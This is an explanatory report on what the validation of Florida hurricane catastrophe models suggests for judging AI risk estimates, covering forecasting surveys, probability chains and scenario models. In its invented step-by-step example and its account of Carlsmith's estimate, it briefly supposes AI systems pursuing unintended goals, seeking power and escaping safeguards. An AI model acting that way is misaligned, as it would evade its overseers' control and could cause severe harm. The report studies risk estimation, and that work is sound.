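# What the regulation of insurance catastrophe models suggests for validating AI risk estimates

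## How catastrophe models and AI risk estimates are made

A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many possible disasters and the losses each would cause, to estimate how likely losses of a given size are. Insurers use these models to set premiums for hurricane, earthquake, flood and wildfire insurance, and to decide how much capital to hold against a bad year. Most insurers license their models from specialist firms called vendors, and different vendors' models often give quite different loss estimates for the same houses. In Florida, an insurer may use a hurricane model to support its rates only after a state panel, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, has found the model acceptable.

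An AI risk estimate is a stated probability, or expected size, of large-scale harm from artificial intelligence, reached by any method. Regulators have begun to ask for such estimates. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define those methods and that experts have not agreed on what they are. Whoever receives an estimate therefore has to validate it, which means testing its results, assumptions and workings to check whether it is fit for its use. Insurers and their regulators have validated catastrophe models in this way for about three decades.

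### Why past claims were not enough

Actuaries can estimate future losses from car accidents or kitchen fires by adjusting recent claims for inflation and projecting them forward. Insurers long treated catastrophes in much the same way, using 5 to 25 years of past losses, according to *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (American Academy of Actuaries, 2018). Their rule of thumb for the worst case was to double the largest loss so far. Hurricane Hugo had cost insurers about $4bn in 1989, so typical maximum reserves were around $8bn, according to The Actuary's *Cat Modeling* (2025). The industry's own researchers used a similar figure in a study of how insurers would absorb two hurricanes of $7bn each, listed in the Insurance Research Council's *Research Publications*.

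Hurricane Andrew hit the coast south of Miami on 24 August 1992 and cost insurers $15.5bn, more than the combined losses from those two hypothetical storms. Lecomte and Gahagan (1998), in *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida*, count nine insurers that failed as a direct result and a tenth that failed because it had to help pay the claims of the other nine. Other counts are higher. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) gives at least 11 failures from official sources and at least 16 from an industry body whose count covered all of 1992 and 1993.

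Hurricane Andrew was not an extraordinary storm. Within months, Karen Clark, whose firm Applied Insurance Research (AIR) had built one of the first hurricane models, wrote in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (1992) that its top winds were nearly the same as Hugo's. But Hugo had struck South Carolina, while Andrew struck a single Florida county with more than half as many people as that whole state. Between 1980 and 1993, the value of insured property in Florida's coastal counties rose from $333bn to $872bn, according to Lecomte and Gahagan. Few hurricanes came during those years to show how much this growth had raised potential losses. Andrew was the first major hurricane to make landfall in Florida for 17 years, according to Verisk, which now owns AIR. Insurers had also stopped tracking how much property they covered in which places, Clark later told Business Insurance. Reinsurers,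 the firms that insure insurers, had been asking them only for premium totals by state (PropertyCasualty360, 2012).

A claims history reflects both how often storms occur and what property is in their path. The property had changed greatly, while the frequency of storms had not. A catastrophe model separates the two, so a vendor can estimate the storms from a century and a half of weather records and combine that estimate with data on the houses that exist today.

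AIR estimated Hurricane Andrew's cost at $13bn within days, well before claims adjusters had finished counting, and the estimate did much to win insurers over. It came close to the final bill, which was good evidence that AIR could estimate the loss from a known storm. It didn't show whether the model was right about how often such storms occur, because AIR already knew that Andrew had happened and where it had gone.

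### Hazard, vulnerability and financial terms

The vendor first builds the hazard part of the model by compiling an event set, a catalogue of simulated disasters, each with an annual rate, which is the average number of times per year the vendor expects it. For a hurricane, the entry gives where the storm crosses the coast, its peak wind speed and the distance from its centre to the strongest winds. All the Florida models start from the same federal database of Atlantic storm tracks, which goes back to the 1850s. *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield, 2026) describes how each vendor then filters and adjusts the data in its own way, with some giving less weight to old storms because they think the climate has since changed. The vendor also has to add storms that nobody has recorded. For example, a 150-year record for Texas contains no Category 5 hurricane,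 the strongest class, but that does not mean Texas cannot have one.

The program uses the event set to calculate the wind speed at each insured address. Meteorologists have good formulas for wind over open water but few reliable measurements over land, so vendors use some judgement about how quickly a storm weakens as it crosses towns and woods. Clark, Manghnani and Chang (2025), in *Catastrophe Risk*, treat the wind calculation as a separate component, so they count four components where most descriptions count three.

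The next part of the model is vulnerability, which for hurricanes relies on judgement more than any other part does. A damage function gives the average repair cost, as a share of replacement cost, for one type of building at one wind speed. A single model can contain tens of thousands of these functions, for different materials, ages, heights and uses. Florida is one of the few places where insurers have given vendors claims data for calibration. Even there, Clark and colleagues write, most of the functions rest on expert judgement, because dividing the claims among so many building types leaves few for each. Damage can also vary between similar buildings at the same wind speed. A tile from a neighbour's roof may break a window, let the wind in and turn a minor repair into a major one, so the model includes a spread around each average.

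The financial part applies the insurance contract's deductibles, limits and reinsurance. This is mostly arithmetic, but the result depends on the spread of damage from the previous step as well as the average. Suppose a house is worth $300,000, the average damage at a given wind speed is 10%, and the owner bears the first $6,000. If every such house suffers exactly 10% damage, the insurer pays $24,000 on each. If half suffer no damage and half suffer 20%, the average damage is still $30,000, but the insurer pays $27,000 on average because the deductible saves it nothing on the undamaged houses. Estimating repair costs takes more judgement. After a large disaster, builders and materials run short and prices rise, which is called demand surge, and some vendors allow for it in this part. Politicians may also press insurers to pay generously, and no vendor can calculate how much this will add.

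### Average annual loss and return periods

The program runs this sequence for thousands of simulated events and collects the losses. An invented event set with three entries illustrates the output.

| Annual rate | Loss | Rate × loss | Chance per year of an event this costly or worse | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $1bn | $0.1bn | 11.7% | about 9 years |
| 0.02 | $10bn | $0.2bn | 2.4% | about 42 years |
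| 0.004 | $50bn | $0.2bn | 0.4% | about 250 years |

The average annual loss is the sum of the third column, $0.5bn. It is the mean loss across all simulated years, and insurers commonly base premiums on it. The fourth column gives exceedance probabilities, the chances that losses in a year reach or exceed given amounts. Two of the events cost $10bn or more, and their rates add up to 0.024. If events occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one of them in a year is 1 − e^(−0.024), or about 2.4%. The return period is one divided by that probability, or 42 years.

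The table covers only the largest single event in a year. Insurers also look at the year's total loss, which can be higher because a $10bn event and a $1bn event may fall in the same year. In this example, the chance of a loss of $11bn or more is 0.4% for a single event and 0.6% for the year's total.

American insurers and their regulators rely heavily on the 1-in-100-year and 1-in-250-year losses when they set capital and buy reinsurance, and European ones rely on the 1-in-200-year loss. In the invented table, the 1-in-100-year loss is $10bn, because a loss of at least that size has a more than 1% chance of occurring each year and a much larger loss has a less than 1% chance. The $50bn event accounts for 40% of the average annual loss but is not reflected in the 1-in-100-year figure. Clark and colleagues warn that treating the 1-in-100-year loss as the cost of a once-in-a-century storm gives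 a false sense of security, since the largest such storms would probably cost far more.

Return-period losses from different causes also cannot be added together. In the American Academy of Actuaries' worked example, the 1-in-100-year losses from hurricane wind, inland flood, storm surge and tornadoes sum to $1,651m, but the 1-in-100-year loss from all causes combined is $1,458m, because the bad years seldom coincide. Average annual losses can be added, so separate estimates for cyberattacks, pandemics and other AI-related harms can be summed if they are annual averages, but not if they are return-period losses.

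### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Actuaries distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about next year's loss. Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness of the world. *The Actuary* gives the example of a forecaster who knows that an average of two hurricanes a year reach the United States but cannot tell how many will come this year, or where. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not being sure that the average is two. Research can reduce epistemic uncertainty but has little effect on aleatory uncertainty.

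The exceedance probabilities in the table account only for randomness. They take the annual rates as given, and the rate of the worst event is the hardest to know. If its true rate is 0.008 instead of 0.004, the average annual loss rises from $0.5bn to $0.7bn. The chance of seeing no such event in 170 years of records is 51% at the lower rate and 26% at the higher rate, so a record without one is only weak evidence for the lower rate. An insurer could therefore charge 40% too much, or nearly 30% too little, for a lifetime without finding out.

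A single catastrophe model shows epistemic uncertainty poorly. Catastrophe models typically come without confidence bands around their loss curves, and Clark and colleagues say that estimating epistemic uncertainty takes several models built on different assumptions. Heitfield's reading of the Florida filings supports them. Seven models approved there in 2021 used substantially the same data, so they disagree mainly because their developers chose different methods and made different judgements.

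### Three kinds of AI risk estimate

The simplest way to estimate an AI risk is to ask people how likely an outcome is and report the median answer. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier questions) and members of the public in May and June 2026 about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100bn of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

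The experts' rapid-progress medians are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, or roughly 0.2% a year from 2030 to 2050 and half that afterwards. It would be misleading to describe 0.2% a year as a 500-year return period, as an insurer might, because the experts do not have a repeating process in mind. Most of their 10% reflects epistemic uncertainty about what kind of technology AI will turn out to be.

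The answers also depend on who gives them. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Before a Harvard event on the subject, audience members answered a similar question, and their mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the audience's self-selection, and partly to changes in the question and the two years of AI progress in between.

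A direct forecast can help a government or a funder decide how much attention the danger deserves, but it gives little help in deciding how to respond unless the forecasters estimate the risk under several conditions. In the institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and then how that risk would change with particular AI capabilities and safeguards. Policymakers can use these conditional estimates to choose between safeguards.

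Another approach is to break the outcome into a chain of conditional probabilities and estimate each one. Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted risk assessment from older safety-critical industries to AI, multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone does. With invented values of 50%, 20% and 10%, the product is 1%. Their method uses broad bands instead of exact values, which is prudent because errors in the three values multiply. If all three are twice what they should be, the true answer is 0.125%, and if all three are half what they should be, it is 8%. Assessors of a particular AI system use such estimates to decide which of its hazards need attention. This approach has an advantage over a direct forecast because a critic can accept two of the probabilities and dispute the third.

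The third approach, a scenario model with simulated losses, most closely resembles a catastrophe model. Modellers describe a specific course of events, such as a criminal group using AI to break into company networks, and estimate how often someone attempts it, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. With 100 attempts a year, a 2% success rate and $50m of damage per success, the expected loss is $100m a year. Because these inputs are uncertain, modellers give each a range and draw values from the ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this type developed at the research organisation SaferAI. It is intended for developers deciding whether to release a model and for regulators setting limits on risk, similar to the American aviation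 limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Chains and scenario models are both AI risk models, meaning estimates built from explicit steps, each with its own number, that others can inspect. However, most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. A more capable AI system might raise both the number of attempts and the success rate, which would make the worst years worse than the simulation shows. A modeller with ten inputs would have 45 pairs to check for such links.

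A more basic difficulty is deciding what belongs in the event set. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) express the total loss from AI as an insurer would, as a random number of events each with a random cost. They observe that the formula is useless to anyone who does not know what could go wrong. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has thought of yet. A vendor can generate hurricanes that no one has seen by varying the track and wind speed of known ones, but an AI catastrophe may belong to no known type. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team keep writing detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate their probabilities and costs. The list would grow over time, but at any given moment a scenario model covers only the scenarios on its list. A direct forecast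 can include an allowance for unimagined catastrophes, but nobody except the forecaster can check the size or basis of that allowance.

### Where the two fields are alike and where they differ

Both fields deal with events too rare to settle disagreements quickly. Murray and colleagues complain that there is little data on harms AI has caused. An earthquake modeller might have the same problem with a city that has not had an earthquake for 200 years.

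In both fields, the people who know most keep some of their knowledge private. Catastrophe model vendors publish a good deal of technical documentation but treat some core assumptions as trade secrets. Clark and colleagues say this makes it hard for an insurer to find out which assumptions drive its own losses. AI developers hold the test results for their systems, and participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper worried that developers under-report evaluations and publicise successes more than failures.

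The people who make and use estimates also have a stake in the results. Vendors sell catastrophe models to insurers, and an insurer that wants to raise its premiums has a reason to prefer a pessimistic model, a possibility Heitfield examines. An AI developer that assesses its own product before release has a reason to prefer a low estimate, while researchers whose field becomes more important as the danger grows have a reason to prefer a high one.

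The first advantage hurricane modellers have over AI risk modellers is a historical record. Lecomte and Gahagan count 57 hurricanes that struck Florida between 1900 and 1997, 24 of them major. The record has little data on the most extreme storms, with only one Category 5, but it establishes the frequency of ordinary storms well enough to expose a badly wrong model. Modellers of terrorism and cyberattacks have much less data. Measuring how much AI adds to cybercrime also requires knowing how much there would be without AI, and Jackson and colleagues expect this baseline to become harder to observe as criminals adopt AI in ways that leave no obvious trace.

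Hurricanes also obey fixed physical laws, even if the climate changes. The Actuary contrasts the "equations of motion" behind storms and earthquakes with the "equations of notion" behind terrorism and lawsuits, where results depend on how people think. AI risk depends on people too, and on a technology whose capabilities can change between assessments.

Finally, an insurer's loss is a sum of money fixed by contract, and every catastrophe model reports losses in money. AI risk estimates variously cover financial damage, deaths, extinction and loss of control over humanity's future. Even estimates that look alike may use different thresholds. California's law on advanced AI sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1bn of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's question used almost the same number of deaths but a damage figure a hundred times as large.

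## Measuring how far estimates disagree and finding out why

Two estimates of the same danger may differ because their makers disagree or because they were answering different questions. Anyone comparing the estimates should first match the harm, the deadline, the conditions and the type of average, then measure the gap that remains, and finally trace it to the part of the calculation that produces it. Florida's rules have made hurricane models easy to match, so an economist could measure how much they disagree and put a price on the disagreement. Matching AI risk estimates takes much more work.

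### Seven models of the same houses

The Florida Commission gives every vendor the same forms to fill in. On one, the vendor states the average annual loss per dollar of insured property in each ZIP code, assuming no deductible. Heitfield, of the Federal Reserve Board, compiled these figures for seven approved models in 2019 and again in 2021, averaging each vendor's figures for wood-frame and masonry homes.

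Heitfield measured the spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the seven models' estimates divided by their mean. Across 560 ZIP codes it averaged 0.34 in 2019 and 0.31 in 2021, and it ranged from 0.15 in some ZIP codes to 0.62 in others. For a house insured for $300,000 in a ZIP code with average risk and spread in 2021, the estimates have a mean of about $1,275 a year and a standard deviation of about $400, so one approved model could easily give $900 and another $1,700.

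The models identify broadly the same places as most dangerous, but their estimates differ in how steeply the risk falls from south to north and from the coast inland. In the riskiest quarter of ZIP codes, the lowest projections are similar to the average projection for the next-riskiest quarter.

Because the vendors worked from much the same data, Heitfield rules out sampling error and unequal access to data as the main causes of their disagreement. The vendors adjust the storm record differently, use different engineering models to estimate the wind at an address from a storm's track, and rely to different degrees on claims, engineering studies and judgement when they estimate damage. They also make different economic assumptions about repair costs.

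This traces the disagreement to the developers' judgements, but it does not show how much comes from each stage. Measuring that would require swapping one component at a time, for example by running one vendor's storms through another vendor's damage functions. Outsiders cannot do this while vendors keep core assumptions secret, but a vendor can do something similar with its own product. *The Prediction Racket* (Weinkle, 2013), a doctoral thesis on Florida's insurance politics, compares two versions of one commercial model, one with and one without storm-surge damage mistaken for wind damage. The version that includes this damage gives a higher average annual loss, and the difference is the effect of that single assumption.

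### What the disagreement costs homeowners

Heitfield describes two ways a wider spread of model estimates could raise premiums. One is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose odds are unknown. An insurer with this aversion may believe a model with a mid-range estimate and still charge as if the most pessimistic model were right.

Insurers can also choose selectively among approved models, which Heitfield calls cherry picking. Suppose three approved models put the expected yearly claims on a house at $800, $1,000 and $1,400, and the regulator lets an insurer charge up to 20% more than the figure from the model it submits. The three price caps are then $960, $1,200 and $1,680. An insurer that wants to charge more than $1,200 will submit the third model, even if it believes another is more accurate. If that model's vendor then raises its figure to $1,600, the cap rises to $1,920, although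 the other two vendors have changed nothing. A regulator that set the cap from its own model would remove this incentive. Heitfield thinks Florida's regulator probably combines the two approaches, because it has a public model built at Florida International University but also considers what insurers submit.

To test whether spread and premiums move together, Heitfield used average homeowners' premiums by ZIP code from the Federal Insurance Office, part of the US Treasury. The regression relates the logarithm of the premium to the logarithm of the coefficient of variation, controlling for the models' mean loss and its square, house prices, population density and income. The squared term is a proxy for the risk of extreme losses, for which there was no direct measure. A 1% larger spread went with a 0.19% higher premium in 2019 and a 0.36% higher premium in 2021.

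Those results compare different places, which may differ in ways the controls don't cover. For example, a ZIP code where the models disagree might also be prone to some other hazard. Heitfield therefore split each variable into a ZIP code's average over the two years and its change between them. Several vendors made major updates in that time, which changed the spread. Comparing each ZIP code with itself removes the influence of anything that stayed fixed, and this gave an elasticity of 0.14. An estimate that also used the differences between places was 0.26.

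In the median ZIP code, where the premium was around $3,270 in 2021, these elasticities imply that 10% less spread would save a homeowner about $50 or about $90 a year, depending on which elasticity is used. In the most expensive ZIP code, the higher elasticity implies a saving of nearly $1,500. The $50 estimate is safer, though it depends on a single round of model updates. Both estimates leave out ZIP codes with too few insurers or policies to protect anonymity, so they cover about three quarters of Florida's population but not much of its countryside.

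The data cannot separate the two explanations, because price regulation constrains insurers throughout Florida. Heitfield suggests comparing Florida with states that regulate less. The answer would affect the remedy, because requiring insurers to use a blend of several models targets selective choice of models, while better science should help in either case.

Weinkle gives some direct evidence that users choose models for the results they give. In 2012 the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's assessed a bond whose buyers would lose money if a hurricane cost Citizens, Florida's state-created insurer, too much. AIR offered one event set based on its standard assumptions and another that assumed unusually warm seas. The agency used the warm-sea version because it gave a higher chance of loss. A year earlier, some writers in the insurance press had recommended a new model from the vendor RMS,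 which gave much higher estimates than before, as a way to raise weak reinsurance prices. The agency was being cautious and the writers had a commercial motive, but both favored a model for its consequences rather than its science.

An AI developer would have the same freedom to choose among accepted methods of risk assessment, but would benefit from the lowest risk estimate. If those methods give estimates that differ tenfold, the choice of method could affect the result more than the system being assessed does.

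### The range for a 100-year hurricane

*The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (Weinkle and Pielke, 2017) reports much larger disagreement. Estimates from five models for the 100-year hurricane ranged from $33bn to $192bn, according to Dusseau et al. (2026). Weinkle's earlier thesis gave a range of $18bn to $146bn for models approved under the Commission's 2009 standards, all applied to the same insured property.

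The two ends of the later range are the edges of 95% confidence bands, so the sixfold gap between them includes the uncertainty within each model as well as any disagreement between models. Five identical models, each with a band from $33bn to $192bn, would produce the same range. Heitfield's coefficient has the opposite limitation, because it compares central estimates and ignores the uncertainty around each. It also concerns average annual losses in single ZIP codes, which should be easier to estimate than a rare statewide loss. The spread of central estimates shows how much the choice of model matters, but deciding how much capital to hold requires the bands as well.

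Weinkle and Pielke argue that modellers choose among conflicting theories partly by the outcomes they prefer, so models come to contain political positions. Heitfield's findings support the view that choices drive the results, but they don't show that vendors made those choices for political reasons. A meteorologist may give less weight to storms from the 1850s because the records seem unreliable.

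### The same questions for experts and superforecasters

The closest thing AI forecasters have to Florida's forms is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked 169 forecasters the same questions. Some were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers.

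The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for questions beyond 2030 they also asked participants to predict each other's answers and rewarded those who did this best. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. The table shows the median forecasts for AI. Catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes a fall in population to below 5,000.

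| AI-caused event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The size of the gap depends on how one measures it. The experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2030 is 35 times the superforecasters', but by 2100 it is only about six times as high. In percentage points, though, the gap grows from 0.3 to almost 10. Percentage points are more useful to a funder weighing AI against other dangers, but ratios are better for tracing a gap to its causes, because most AI risk models multiply probabilities.

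Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's estimates in four months of argument, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since questions about the distant future carried little risk of an embarrassing correction. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

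Some participants had simpler explanations for the persistent disagreement. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one doubted that written comment threads suited such complex subjects, and another recalled waiting more than a week for replies. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. A better-run debate might have changed people's estimates more, so the tournament is weak evidence that the disagreement can't be resolved.

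The organisers also tried to find out where the disagreement came from. In a later survey, they asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can cheaply do all human work or that transforms the world as deeply, would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Doubts about whether AGI will arrive therefore seem to explain little of the gap, and most of it seems to concern what would happen afterwards.

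However, the two questions differ. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about human extinction without naming a cause. When the tournament asked about extinction from any cause by 2100, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts from all fields, the same as in the follow-up. Some of the apparent effect of assuming AGI may therefore come from the change in wording. When the follow-up moved the deadline to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, a little over twofold apart. This suggests that part of the dispute is about how soon disaster would follow, though the longer period also leaves more time for other causes of extinction.

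According to the institute, participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risk. Some of the gap may therefore come from a general tendency to expect or doubt disaster, rather than from disagreement about a particular step in the argument about AI. Evidence about AI alone would not remove that part of the gap.

Early results have not shown which side deserves more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 short-term questions from the tournament whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Participants' accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with their estimates of long-term risk.

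### Newer surveys and what they asked

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly survey, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces as a record of what the public and experts such as computer scientists, economists and technologists believe about AI. The round of May and June 2026 used the tournament's threshold for catastrophe but asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. The institute reports that the median expert put the risk by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, so the assumed pace of progress alone changed the forecast about twelvefold. The tournament's experts, who were not given a pace to assume, had said 0.35%.

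The tournament and the new panel surveyed different people, so the closeness of the tournament's 12% by 2100 to the panel's 10% under rapid progress doesn't show that expert opinion has barely moved since 2022. According to a passage quoted under the institute's announcement, about 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. The change in respondents could hide a real change of opinion in either direction.

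*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that look far more alarming. It reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts, who answered in three rounds and could see one another's answers and reasons and revise their own. The experts thought that if governments and companies add no new safeguards, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which is about 60 times the tournament experts' estimate for 2030.

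Much of this gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues point out that they counted a million deaths as catastrophic, whereas the tournament required about 800 million. They also counted $100bn of financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Other published figures vary just as much in what they cover. The table includes an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, which Hadshar lists for comparison.

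| Estimate | Harm | Deadline | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | None | Median 12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | The same | 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress | Median 2% or 10% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
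| Saeri and colleagues | A million deaths, $100bn of losses or civilisation-scale harm | 2030 | No new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |
| Ord | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 2120 | None | 10% |

Public estimates are even harder to compare than those in this table. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known individuals' estimates of the chance of "doom", from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Many such estimates have no deadline, and "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of power or some other existential catastrophe, so we can't tell how far these people disagree until they have answered the same question.

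Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement between estimates. The institute's 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100bn of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives roughly 15% by 2031. This is lower than the estimate from Saeri and colleagues, although it should be higher, because a threshold of 50 deaths is much easier to reach than one of a million. Part of the reason may be that Saeri and colleagues' experts could count intangible harms and damage that builds up without any single event.

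The type of average may explain another part of the disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute reports medians. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was more than three times the median for the same answers. A deadline made little difference in that survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years, compared with 16.2% for the question without a deadline.

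Conditions can also be too vague to match across experts. Saeri and colleagues asked experts what would happen if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", and the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. Two experts' estimates under this condition could therefore differ because they disagree about AI or about what counts as pragmatic.

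Estimates also depend on the format in which people answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that different wordings produce substantially different survey results. In the most extreme case, a public survey that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when people gave odds instead of percentages, as a reader noted under the institute's announcement. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities. A reviewer comparing two AI risk estimates should still check whether one group answered in odds, such as "1 in 50,000", and the other in percentages.

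### Tracing a gap step by step

Once two estimates answer the same question, breaking each into a chain of probabilities can show where they differ. In this invented example, two assessors estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by the same date. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Assessor A | Assessor B | Ratio | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build a highly capable system | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 13% |
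| It pursues goals its developers did not intend | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 35% |
| Safeguards fail to stop it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 30% |
| The result is a catastrophe | 0.2 | 0.55 | 2.75 | 22% |
| All four steps | 0.1% | 9.9% | 99 | 100% |

The final estimates differ about a hundredfold, although the assessors never differ by more than a factor of five on any step. The disagreement looks like four ordinary differences of opinion, all in the same direction. Someone who saw only the totals might think one of the estimates was absurd.

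The last column uses logarithms because the logarithms of the four ratios add up to the logarithm of 99. Percentage points would be misleading because the gain from each step depends on the order in which the assessors settle their differences. If assessor A adopts B's figure for the second step and keeps the others, A's total rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, a gain of 0.4 points. If A has already adopted B's other three figures, the same change raises the total from 2% to 9.9%, a gain of about eight points. The ratio is five in either order.

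The second and third steps account for about two thirds of this gap. Evidence on whether AI systems develop unintended goals, and whether safeguards contain them, would narrow it more than another study of how soon capable systems will arrive. Averaging the two totals at this stage would hide which steps the assessors disagree on most.

Real estimates can go through the same process if their steps are published. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, gave a 65% chance that advanced AI systems able to plan and act strategically will be feasible by 2070, and 80% that there will then be strong incentives to build them. He gave 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than versions that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use, and 65% to some systems then seeking power with severe effects, such as more than $1trn of damage. Multiplying the four gives about 14%. Carlsmith's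 estimate for an existential catastrophe is lower, at 5%. A critic who accepts the other three figures but puts the third at 10% gets 3.4% instead of 14%, and both can see that they disagree about how likely it is that safe versions will be much harder to build.

The method works less well when people divide the problem differently. One assessor may treat a failed safeguard as a separate step while another includes it in the chance of unintended behaviour. They need to agree on a common set of steps before comparing numbers, much as Florida's vendors have to report losses for the same types of house. Some forecasters decide on a total first and then choose steps to fit it. Comparing their steps shows how they justify the gap between their totals, but may not show what caused it.

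### When agreement should reassure

The Florida models' average spread fell slightly between 2019 and 2021. Better science could have caused this, but so could vendors adjusting their estimates towards their competitors'. Heitfield's figures don't show which happened, so the narrower spread alone doesn't show that the models became more accurate.

Weinkle argues that agreement between models means little unless their assumptions are independent. Suppose a flaw in the federal storm database that the Florida models share makes every model's estimate wrong by 30% in the same direction, and each vendor's own choices add an error of around 10%. The results will differ by only about 10%, and the spread will not reveal the shared error. Heitfield's coefficient is therefore best read as a minimum for the uncertainty about hurricane losses.

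AI experts also read many of the same papers and test results, and those who work for developers share an interest in how the public sees the technology. Survey methods can make their estimates even less independent. Saeri and colleagues kept their experts anonymous, which reduces the pressure to follow famous names, but the experts saw one another's answers before revising their own. This can correct misunderstandings, though it also means that agreement in the last round is not 272 separate pieces of evidence, so a reviewer would want to see the first-round answers as well.

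Agreement is more persuasive when it comes from people with different data, methods and interests. If an AI developer and one of its critics, working separately, both arrived at 1%, that would deserve more attention than the same figure from five developers. Even then, both could be making the same mistake. The tournament's experts and superforecasters were far apart on the probability of an AI catastrophe, yet both groups thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the probability at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

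## Testing estimates against recorded events

The Olympiad forecasts can now be scored because the outcome was known within three years. It is too early to score a forecast about 2100, and an insurer would need centuries to test an estimate of a 1-in-250-year flood. A reviewer can still check what such estimates imply about more common events. If a hurricane model produces twice as many moderate storms as Florida has had, there is little reason to trust its estimates of severe storms either. But a model that gets moderate storms right may still be badly wrong about severe ones, so checking against past events is more useful for finding bad estimates than for confirming good ones.

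### Adjusting past losses and setting a baseline

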